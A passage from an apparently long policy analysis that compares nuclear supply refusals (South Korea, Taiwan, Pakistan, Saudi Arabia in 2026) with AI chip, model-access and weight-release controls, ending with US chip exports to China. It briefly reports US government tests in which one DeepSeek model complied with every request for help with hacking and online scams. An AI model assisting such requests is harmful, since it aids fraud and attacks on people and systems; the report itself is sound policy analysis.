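American diplomats told Seoul that the French plant would endanger the financing of a second power reactor and, more seriously, the alliance. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea another reactor, also objected. South Korea canceled the plant in January 1976 and never built a bomb, though some weapons research continued for a while. Decades later, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

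Taiwan began working on nuclear weapons after China's 1964 nuclear test. Canada sold it a research reactor much like India's Cirus, and the United States sold it power reactors and fuel. But the United States refused to help with reprocessing and discouraged other suppliers from doing so. American officials suspected Taiwan of reprocessing in secret, and in 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to give up reprocessing.

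Taiwan resumed the work anyway. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. American officials then made Taiwan close the research reactor and dismantle its reprocessing equipment. Taiwan's dependence on the United States let Washington stop the program, but it did not keep Taiwan from trying again, and the threat could work only after someone had discovered the program.

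These two cases are the best evidence that a supplier gains power over a recipient that needs it. Matthew Kroenig, in the Atlantic Council's *Experts react*, also credits American influence with preventing fuel-making in both places. But most of that influence came from military protection, since Park could have found another source of reactor fuel more easily than a replacement for 40,000 American troops.

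Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, draws a similar conclusion from four cases in the 1970s. Governments were most likely to give up enrichment and reprocessing if they considered their relationship with Washington vital and believed fuel-making would endanger it. Cleary judges the record mixed, because American officials often put other goals ahead of non-proliferation.

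### Iran and Pakistan had alternatives

The Shah's Iran was one of those cases. The United States had already supplied a research reactor when talks on a large power program began in 1974. The Shah planned to buy six to eight American reactors for an estimated $6.8 billion. American officials wanted a veto over the reprocessing of U.S.-supplied fuel, but they worried that strict terms would send the Shah to France or West Germany, which were already negotiating with him.

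The Americans tried to soften the veto by suggesting that Iran share a reprocessing plant with other countries. Iran's negotiators took this as an attempt to put Iran under foreign control and rejected it in 1975. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger supported the idea in public but privately called it a "fraud," partly because Iran could throw out the foreign partners and keep the plant. In 1976 the Americans offered to buy back the used fuel instead. If they chose not to buy it and no shared plant could be arranged, Iran could reprocess it alone. Iran rejected this offer too.

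Carter took office in 1977 promising a tougher policy, and Cleary finds that Iran's chief negotiator then seemed more open to a shared plant. The revolution came before the two countries signed an agreement. An unfinished negotiation is weak evidence, but the fear that firmness would drive Iran away had not yet come true.

Canada cut off fuel for a power reactor near Karachi in 1976, and within a few years Pakistan was making the fuel itself. France, under American pressure, backed out of a contract for a reprocessing plant in 1978. Pakistan concentrated on enriching uranium, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. A threat to withhold something also loses much of its force when the supplier needs help from the same government. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, then restored it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help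 against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

### The rules suppliers built

India's test convinced suppliers that they needed common rules. In 1975 the United States led the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. If every major seller imposes the same conditions, a country that one seller refuses cannot simply buy from another.

The most important of these conditions is full-scope safeguards, under which the IAEA inspects all of a recipient's peaceful nuclear material. Suppliers had often asked for inspections only of what they sold, so India could accept inspectors at Tarapur while keeping them out of the Cirus reactor. The United States made full-scope safeguards a condition of its exports in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did the same in 1992. In 2011 the group also agreed that buyers of enrichment or reprocessing technology should accept the wider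 inspections of the Additional Protocol or a suitable regional arrangement.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not binding. Russia sold fuel for India's Tarapur plant in 2001 over the objections of most members. The exception for India was the most damaging, because the United States had founded the group in response to India's nuclear test and then asked it to exempt India.

Section 123 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act also requires a "123 agreement" before any large nuclear export. The United States has 26 such agreements, covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The law sets nine conditions, including that the partner not use American supplies for weapons, keep them under safeguards permanently, and get American permission before passing them to a third country. If the partner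 tests a bomb or violates its IAEA agreement, the United States can demand the return of everything it supplied.

The partner also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material. This requirement covers both fuel shipped by the United States and material made with American equipment. A country that burns Russian fuel in an American reactor, for example, needs American permission to extract the plutonium. The requirement does not apply to a country that buys nothing American, so it gives the United States less control as American companies sell fewer reactors.

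A 123 agreement does not authorize any particular sale. Varnum explains that companies still need export licenses, and that reprocessing usually requires a further arrangement between the governments. The law therefore stages access, but the United States has sometimes relaxed the last stage by granting standing approval for reprocessing to Japan, India and Euratom, the European atomic energy organization.

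Some of the best evidence that suppliers can toughen their terms after first supplying comes from 1978, when Congress imposed stricter terms on countries that were already customers. Officials feared that partners would leave, but Jodi Lieberman, whom Varnum quotes, observes that the United States still concluded or renegotiated agreements with many countries. Few of them could easily buy elsewhere then. By 2012 the American share of the world market had fallen so far that Varnum doubted the same approach would work as well again.

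### Article IV and the "inalienable right"

Recipients base their own legal argument on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Many governments conclude from this that they have a right to enrich uranium, as long as inspectors can see the plant.

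The article does not mention enrichment. It requires peaceful programs to conform to the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons, so a government that cannot show its program is peaceful has a weaker claim. Cleary describes the traditional American position as deliberately vague, neither recognizing nor denying a right to make nuclear fuel.

Even if countries have a right to build an enrichment plant, that right does not oblige anyone to sell them one. The phrase "the fullest possible exchange" is open to dispute over what is possible, and suppliers have taken advantage of this. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never directly transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

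Article IV has had more influence on whether countries will promise not to enrich. A Turkish official or expert told Varnum that giving up enrichment would be unfair to future generations, who might need it. Turkey had no plans to enrich, but Varnum concluded from interviews there that it would have turned down a 123 agreement that required the promise. By not insisting on the promise, the United States kept some influence. It delayed the agreement until 2008, when it was satisfied that Turkey had improved its export controls.

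Suppliers have repeatedly proposed shared fuel plants or a common fuel reserve to make national plants unnecessary, but these proposals have rarely changed what a government wanted. As Cleary explains, most countries can already buy fuel easily on the open market. A guarantee of supply adds little for them, and it does nothing for a government that wants the technology for prestige or as a step toward a bomb.

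### The Emirates' promise not to enrich

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised in its 123 agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. Supporters called this the "gold standard" and hoped other countries would accept the same terms. Of the 26 agreements in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan contain the promise (Menton 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). Jordan would not make the promise, and Vietnam signed an agreement in 2014 without a binding commitment.

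Taiwan accepted because it had no good alternative to American supply, as Varnum predicted in 2012. The UAE had alternatives, but it was starting its nuclear program from nothing and wanted to reassure Washington. A country that hopes to enrich uranium one day, or that considers the promise not to an insult, has much less reason to agree.

The United States did not push for the promise consistently either. In January 2012 the Obama administration told Congress it would decide case by case whether to ask for it. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, said publicly that she disliked the term "gold standard" because it implied other agreements were inferior.

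The UAE's agreement gives it a contractual right to ask for new terms if the United States gives another country in the region a better deal. A concession to one country can therefore undo terms the United States had already secured from another. Energy Central reports that the UAE threatened to reopen its agreement after President Obama accepted continued enrichment in Iran.

### Saudi Arabia in 2026

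The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated a civilian nuclear agreement for more than a decade, mostly because Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. The Trump administration signed a 30-year agreement that requires neither in July 2026 and submitted it to Congress in August. The agreement will take effect in mid-December unless both chambers vote against it, and they would probably need two-thirds majorities to overcome a veto. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reports that congressional aides expected a close vote in the Senate but doubted that opponents could override a veto.

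The agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia leaves open whether Saudi Arabia can enrich uranium, although President Trump wrote that "There will be no enrichment of material!" The two countries will spend two years jointly studying whether enrichment there makes sense, and can then agree in writing to proceed. Enrichment would start at no more than 5% and could rise to 20% after another study. Enriching uranium to 5% takes about 87% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 20% takes about 97%.

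Menton notes that the text does not oblige the United States to supply the technology, and doubts that the study could find a commercial case for it in a country that does not yet have a power reactor. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said much the same. If they are right, the agreement mainly postpones the dispute.

But the United States may have agreed in advance to how long its refusal will last. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free to pursue it after ten years, alone or with another country. The public text does not include this term, though two confidential letters that accompany it may.

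The terms matter more than usual because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did. The agreement replaces the Additional Protocol with an inspection arrangement that covers only sites involved in cooperation with the United States. The Arms Control Association argues that inspectors would therefore have no clear right to look for an undeclared plant elsewhere in the country.

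Supporters answer that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to China or Russia, which ask for fewer assurances. That is plausible for reactors but much less so for enrichment. Both countries have worked with Saudi Arabia on other nuclear projects, but neither has supplied it with enrichment technology. Russia also prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, so a customer that makes its own fuel is worth less to it.

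Saudi Arabia is a useful comparison because it had received no American power reactor. The United States still softened its refusal, apparently to win reactor sales and keep competitors out. If Saudi Arabia had been an existing customer, the same change would have looked like strong evidence that the first sale weakened the refusal.

Trump also added a condition after his energy secretary signed the agreement. He posted that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia's joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel. The agreement does not contain that condition, but according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the White House insists that cooperation will not go ahead unless Saudi Arabia joins.

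### South Korea in 2026

South Korea now runs a large reactor fleet and exports reactors, but it still needs written American consent to enrich uranium. Its current agreement with the United States allows enrichment only below 20%. Seoul wants standing approval for low-level enrichment and reprocessing, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026).

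After a summit in October 2025, the United States said it would support a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing in South Korea, reversing a policy in place since the 1970s. The Arms Control Association reports that any program will not involve American enrichment technology. Talks opened in June 2026 but had made no progress by early December, as the South Korean ambassador's briefing showed (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says*).

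South Korea has regularly cited the permissions other countries have. In 2012 it pointed to the standing approvals for Japan, India and Euratom. Four days after the Saudi agreement was signed, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that it strengthened Seoul's case. We would expect such appeals if precedent makes refusal harder. However, Washington had made its main concession to Seoul eight months before the Saudi agreement, and the new precedent has not restarted the talks.

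A better explanation is that the dependence is now less one-sided. The United States wants to quadruple its nuclear power capacity by 2050, and an American official said in October that it needs experienced Korean companies to help, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. South Korea could not offer comparable help in 1976.

### Comparing the cases

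| Recipient | Already given | Refused or cut off | What the recipient did | Whether the supplier held firm | Mechanism the case supports | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A share in the wartime bomb project | Atomic secrets, 1946 | Tested a bomb in 1952 | Until 1958 | Less left to build | Strong science of its own |
| China | Training, a reactor and enrichment equipment | Prototype bomb, 1959; advisers, 1960 | Tested a bomb in 1964 | Yes | Less left to build | It had already decided to build a bomb |
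| India | Cirus; Tarapur and its fuel | Canadian help, 1974; American fuel, by 1982 | Copied reactors, found other fuel, tested again | Canada until 2010; the United States wavered, then relented in 2008 | Less left to build; access that feels owed | Rivalry with China; American strategy |
| South Korea | A power reactor, loans and troops | Reprocessing, 1975 | Canceled the French plant | Until 2025 | Dependence | Fear of losing military protection |
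| Taiwan | Power reactors, fuel and protection | Reprocessing | Promised to stop in 1976, resumed, stopped in 1988 | Yes | Dependence | Isolation; a CIA informant |
| Iran under the Shah | A research reactor | A free hand in reprocessing, 1974–78 | Rejected the terms, then softened | Wavered before 1977 | None clearly | Revolution ended the talks |
| Pakistan | A Canadian power reactor | Canadian fuel, 1976; a French plant, 1978 | Made fuel and enriched uranium | Canada and France did; American aid returned | Less left to build, weakly | Stolen designs; Chinese help |
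| Saudi Arabia | No American power reactor | Enrichment, for over a decade | Kept asking | Softened in 2026 | None, since there was no first grant | Reactor sales; competition |

These cases differ most clearly in what the recipient still needed. South Korea and Taiwan needed protection every year, so the United States could threaten to withdraw it. China had needed to learn how to run an enrichment plant, and by 1960 the Soviet Union could not take back what it had taught.

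Earlier supply rarely seems to have made it difficult for suppliers to refuse. The best example of it doing so is Tarapur, where a contract bound the United States. More often, the supplier refused readily and the recipient went ahead anyway, or the supplier gave way because it wanted something unrelated to the earlier supply, such as help in Afghanistan.

These cases don't show how often partial access leads to trouble. If we exclude Iran, where the talks never finished, and Saudi Arabia, six recipients remain, and two of them gave up their weapons work. Even if those six were a random sample, the true share of recipients that give up weapons work could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

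The known refusals are far from a random sample. Historians write about refusals that led to a bomb or a diplomatic crisis, while a government that asked for a reprocessing plant in 1970, was refused and dropped the matter may have left only a single cable in an archive.

The cases are also not independent of one another. India's 1974 test is a large part of why the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan so hard two years later. And because the United States was a supplier or applied pressure in nearly all of the cases, they may reflect American power more than how suppliers generally behave. Estimating how often suppliers refuse after first supplying would require a list of every country that received some nuclear help and then asked for more, including the requests that came to nothing, and many of those records are still secret.

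## Which nuclear lessons apply to AI

South Korea still needed American protection when its suppliers refused it, but China had already learned most of what it needed when its supplier did the same. If an AI supplier refuses a second request, the recipient could be in either position, depending largely on what the supplier has already handed over.

| Property | Nuclear material | AI chips | Hosted access | Published weights |
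|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, one by one | The provider can count accounts and requests | No |
| Can the recipient copy it? | No | No | Not the model, but its answers can train another | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Does it need resupply? | Reactor fuel does, every year or two | Old chips keep working, but keeping up takes new ones | Yes, with every request | Only to get a newer model |
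| How fast does it lose value? | Hardly at all | Within a few years | At once, when the provider stops | It falls behind newer models within months, but keeps its dangerous abilities |
| How many others can supply it? | A few states | One to three firms at many steps of production | Several American and Chinese developers | Anyone with a copy |

### Chips and enriched uranium

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear material, because officials can count them and few firms can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers their supply chain even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield estimates that a register of the most advanced chips could start with reports from six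 companies. Fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are that advanced, so the register would not cover ordinary electronics.

Smuggled chips are a less lasting problem than smuggled plutonium, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a smuggler has to keep bringing in new ones. But a cluster of chips can train one model after another, and its owner can copy each model without limit, whereas a country that puts enriched uranium into a bomb can't use that uranium for another. Officials can therefore use a count of chips to estimate how fast a country can make models, but not to find out who ends up with them.

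The nuclear comparison fails when the user and the chips are in different countries. A bomb-maker must physically possess the uranium, but an AI developer can use chips remotely. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand, an inspector could have counted every chip in China correctly and missed the ones Moonshot used. Just Security (2026) lists overseas data centers alongside smuggling among the ways Chinese developers get around American export controls. In its November rule on rented compute, BIS tries to fix this by looking at who uses the chips.

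Missing chips are also harder to find than missing uranium because they give off no radiation (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). One remedy Belfield describes is to send a chip a coded query and time the reply. Signals travel at most 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if a chip were moved from Frankfurt to Beijing, about 7,800 kilometers away, the round trip from a server in Frankfurt would take at least 52 milliseconds.

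Belfield also discusses chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving signed permission. A supplier could then switch off a chip after delivering it, which has never been possible with uranium. However, O'Keefe (2024) cautions in *Chips for Peace* that nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would withstand a well-resourced adversary.

### Hosted access and leased fuel

Hosted access to a model resembles leased reactor fuel, in that the supplier can stop providing it. Cutting off a model takes effect at once, while a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel it already has. But the customer can usually replace a model faster too. A company can often switch to a competing model within days, whereas fuel has to fit a particular reactor, and India needed American help to find another supplier for Tarapur.

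This comparison fails for distillation, in which another developer can extract some of a model's ability from its answers, much as a reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used fuel. A fuel supplier can arrange to take the used fuel back, but a model's provider cannot take back the answers.

In April 2026, the Trump administration accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale campaigns to steal American AI systems, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. A provider has to refuse that kind of customer before sending the answers. Leasing nuclear fuel gives a supplier influence because it can threaten to stop supply later, but that threat has little force once an AI customer has collected enough examples.

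### Published weights and stolen designs

Published weights have no close nuclear counterpart. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues reached this view while arguing for chip controls, and that they thought releasing weights could undermine those controls.

The closest nuclear parallel to model weights is probably the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands. Because the designs were information, Khan could copy them, and no supplier could get them back. His network later sold centrifuge technology to other countries. To that extent, nuclear suppliers have faced the same problem, and refusing to sell Pakistan a finished plant did not solve it.

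But Pakistan still had to buy parts abroad, build a plant and learn to run it, and suppliers could obstruct each of those steps. Someone who downloads a model and has enough chips can run it the same day. Denying that person more chips limits how many people the copy can serve but doesn't change what it can do.

### How researchers use the analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover the early years of the technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The works often cite the IAEA as a model. Critics of that model argue that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI develops faster than an international agency can respond, and that governments don't agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Mauricio Baker, one of the authors reviewed, answers that inspection could become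 manageable if it focuses on chips.

Hatz's main finding is that most of these authors' arguments do not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence. Others study failures, or cite ambitious proposals from the 1940s to argue that ambitious proposals deserve consideration now. A common example of failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. An AI agreement that froze today's ranking of countries would probably meet the same objection.

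Hatz is right that a poorly matched comparison can still produce a useful warning, but predicting whether a refusal will hold takes a closer match. South Korea's case offers some guidance about a customer that needs new chips every few years, but very little about one that already has the weights. Hatz also points out that AI is changing so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

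Any bargain modeled on Atoms for Peace also needs a line between what recipients may and may not have. For uranium, the level of enrichment helps draw that line. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series by Hatz and a co-author, argues that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material. It also warns that denying hardware could deepen political divisions and provoke an arms race.

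Under the proposed "if-then commitments," development would continue unless tests found an ability that the parties had agreed in advance to treat as a trigger. Like DeepSeek's red lines, this gate is based on what a model can do. It avoids the problem of compute thresholds going out of date, but it works only if the tests can detect the ability.

### Trading access for restraint

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would offer member states a share in the benefits of AI. They could choose from subsidized access to advanced models, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training for their people, and cash. In return, they would regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard and help keep chips and cloud computing from states outside the agreement. International experts and other members would monitor their compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk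 expulsion and the loss of advanced hardware and software.

The threat of expulsion is weaker when the benefits are hard to take back. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep the compute and weights it had received. The remaining members could immediately end subsidized access to a hosted model, but they could not recover weights, cash already spent, or what people had learned. An agreement that offered only recoverable benefits would be easier to enforce but less attractive to join, because many governments want their own AI so that nobody can cut them off.

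*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes options that include sharing the resources to build AI, access to finished systems, or some of the profits. Some versions are close to development aid and require little in return, while others require the recipient to follow safety standards or support the supplier's foreign policy.

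Cloud computing would be the easiest of these benefits to withhold later, since a provider can reduce or cut off access at any time. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier could break its promises and leave a country that had planned around them more vulnerable than before. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of the report, acknowledges that states seeking influence may consider such dependence an advantage.

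The full report therefore recommends mechanisms that hold suppliers to their commitments. These would make it harder for suppliers to cut recipients off arbitrarily, but could make a justified threat to cut them off more effective, because recipients would trust that they will keep their supply if they comply.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous abilities. These aims conflict whenever the transferred technology produces those abilities.

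Belfield's version relies most directly on chips. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries that make advanced chips would export them in large quantities only to states that the agency had found compliant. Those states could then build up the compute for frontier AI, but they would have to regulate large training runs and keep track of their chips. Belfield also proposes stronger domestic rules and a joint project by the United States and its allies to train frontier models.

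If a state stopped complying, exporters would stop selling it advanced chips until it complied again. This could work with the cooperation of only five producers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group depends on the cooperation of 48 governments.

The refused state would keep the chips it had. If it started level with the leading developers and their computing power quadrupled every year, it would have a quarter of their computing power after one year and a sixteenth after two. It would fall behind quickly, but it could keep training models, and better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips. Belfield accepts that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for these institutions. Anthropic's account of how it trained its 2026 models suggests that such improvements are already happening.

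Belfield also expects the agreement to attract a political complaint often made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides countries into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. Gulf states that buy many chips but lack strong AI regulation could resent it most.

### Chinese models as another supplier

All these proposals assume that losing American and allied technology would hurt. This assumption is reasonable for chips but weaker for models. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, while most of the best American ones remain closed, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Just Security reports that downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A developer that has already published its weights also cannot later join in refusing access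 to them, even if its government wants it to.

An American company that turns away a suspicious customer may send that customer to a model with fewer safeguards, which may suit someone with bad intentions better. Just Security's August article reports that in tests by the US government's AI center, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

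American companies also use Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their report describes Chinese open-weight models as already widely used across the American economy and hard to track, and attributes their popularity to cost, easy customization and near-frontier performance. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash had deployed several Chinese model families.

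Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, gives some of the report's figures. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text when customers use them through an API. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure is a poor guide to the whole market. It may be too high because OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most, or too low because its records leave out companies that run models on their own machines.

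The chairmen warn that removing an adopted foreign technology takes years and costs taxpayers billions of dollars. They base this on telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to pay for its removal.

The comparison probably overstates how long it would take a single company to change models, since replacing a model does not require sending crews to rural cell towers. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, a coding tool whose own model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. Cursor has an unusually easy alternative because SpaceX, which owns it, develops its own models. Across the economy, removal could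 well take years, mainly because many organizations may not know which of their products contain a Chinese model.

This difficulty supports the claim, made in the argument about partial access, that existing users have something to lose. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Outlook India, suggests that the administration may hesitate to act against Chinese models partly because start-ups rely on them. But this would be resistance to withdrawing models already in use, not to refusing access to the next one.

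The chairmen also describe the spread of these models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Giving out downloadable copies is a weak way to do that, because a copy keeps working whatever Beijing decides. China could gain more influence by withholding or charging for later versions, once customers had built their products around the earlier ones.

Chinese authorities have reportedly met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to some of China's most advanced models, Hsu writes in an article for the Hudson Institute. If China does restrict access, countries that the United States refuses access will have fewer alternatives, although models already published will remain available.

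### What a delay is worth

A refusal can delay a recipient even if it eventually finds another supplier. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. A recipient that is denied a new American model might therefore wait about seven months for a Chinese equivalent.

The formula used earlier to weigh a refusal leaves out time. Suppose a recipient with the model would cause 10 units of harm a month until defenders finished protecting themselves, and refusing would not change the date they finished. Delaying the recipient by seven months would prevent 70 units of harm. If the supplier lost 60 units by refusing, refusal would still be the better choice, even though the recipient was certain to get an equivalent model. A three-month delay would prevent only 30 units, so refusing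 would not be worth the loss.

If defenders do nothing with the extra months, the delay only postpones the harm. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, which suggests that seven months could be very useful if people also install the fixes.

Suppliers may be able to lengthen the delay by stopping distillation, though ChinaTalk's estimate implies a limit of 13 or 14 months.

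A refusal also loses value as the model ages. Five months after an American release, a refused recipient may have only two more months to wait, and a few months later it may be able to download something just as good. An AI supplier should therefore be firmest about its newest models and regularly review older refusals. Nuclear suppliers had much less need for such reviews, because an enrichment plant that could make bomb material in 1976 can still do so today.

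## Chip sales to China and the Gulf since 2022

American chip exports are a more direct test than nuclear history of the claim that earlier sales make later ones harder to refuse. Since October 2022, the US government has repeatedly had to decide whether to let China buy better chips than it was already buying. If the claim is right, the chips China is allowed to buy should keep improving, and officials should rarely ban one they previously allowed.

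### Chips designed around the rules

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the links on its two best data-center chips, the A100 and the H100, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the originals.

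In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under the rule. BIS wanted to stop companies from designing chips to fall just under the limits, according to a Romanian news report, *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368. The new rule's lower threshold, which applied to some chips, was 2,400.

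| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted in October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Sold until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted in October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Sold until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Stopped in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Licensed case by case from January 2026 |
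| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | Refused |

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China around what US rules still allowed, without officials having approved any of them as a next step. Officials took about a year to respond to the A800. They then blocked sales of products that Chinese companies were already buying, which should be harder than refusing new ones. But the chips already delivered kept working, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

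The table also shows that the chips China could buy fell behind the best American ones. In 2023 it could buy a chip with the same TPP as the H100. The H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP, and the H200 has 44% of the B200's. The H20 was better for running models than its TPP suggests, because it had fast memory.

### The H20 stopped and restored

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said this "effectively closed" the Chinese market, and the company estimated that it could otherwise have sold $8 billion of H20s in one quarter. In July the administration reversed itself after Huang met Trump, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best* (2025).

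Officials gave several reasons for allowing H20 chip sales to China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the sales to a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025).

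Lutnick also gave the clearest example of using earlier sales to justify more. Quartz reported that he wanted the Chinese to keep using American technology "because they still rely upon it." He said that China was getting only America's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to stay one step ahead of what Chinese companies could build so that they would keep buying American chips.

Lutnick used a customer's dependence as an argument against refusing sales, though dependence is supposed to make a supplier's refusals more effective. To keep a customer dependent, a supplier has to offer something better whenever the customer's own products improve. On Lutnick's reasoning, progress at Huawei would raise the limit on what American companies could sell, even if nobody had decided that the better chip was safe to export.

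Some opponents of H20 sales accepted part of this reasoning. In July the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that the chip significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies could make. In August the committee proposed selling chips only marginally better than China's best mass-produced one, while holding China's total computing power to 10% of America's. The limit on each chip would rise as China's own chips improved. The cap on total computing power would limit the resulting damage, but officials would need a reliable estimate of how much computing power China had.

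The meeting with Huang and the magnet negotiations are more plausible explanations for the reversal than a simple slippery slope. By April 2025, when the administration refused the sales, China had already been buying chips designed to comply with the export rules for more than two years, so that history cannot explain why the same administration agreed to them in July.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Meanwhile, Beijing discouraged its companies from ordering the H20. Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about getting developers "addicted" to American technology insulting, according to OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*.

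### The H200 and its conditions

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This is the best evidence of a slippery slope in the sequence, because the H200 had 6.7 times the total processing performance of the H20, which Lutnick had called Nvidia's fourth-best chip five months earlier. Trump had recently met President Xi Jinping, and Huang had lobbied for months. Beijing's lack of interest in the H20 may also have encouraged Washington to offer a more attractive chip.

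The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026, and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. That limit is just high enough to include AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, and is about a third higher than the TPP of the H200, the chip that most discussion of the change focused on.

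Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- Buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, including customer screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
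- Eligible H200s faced a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

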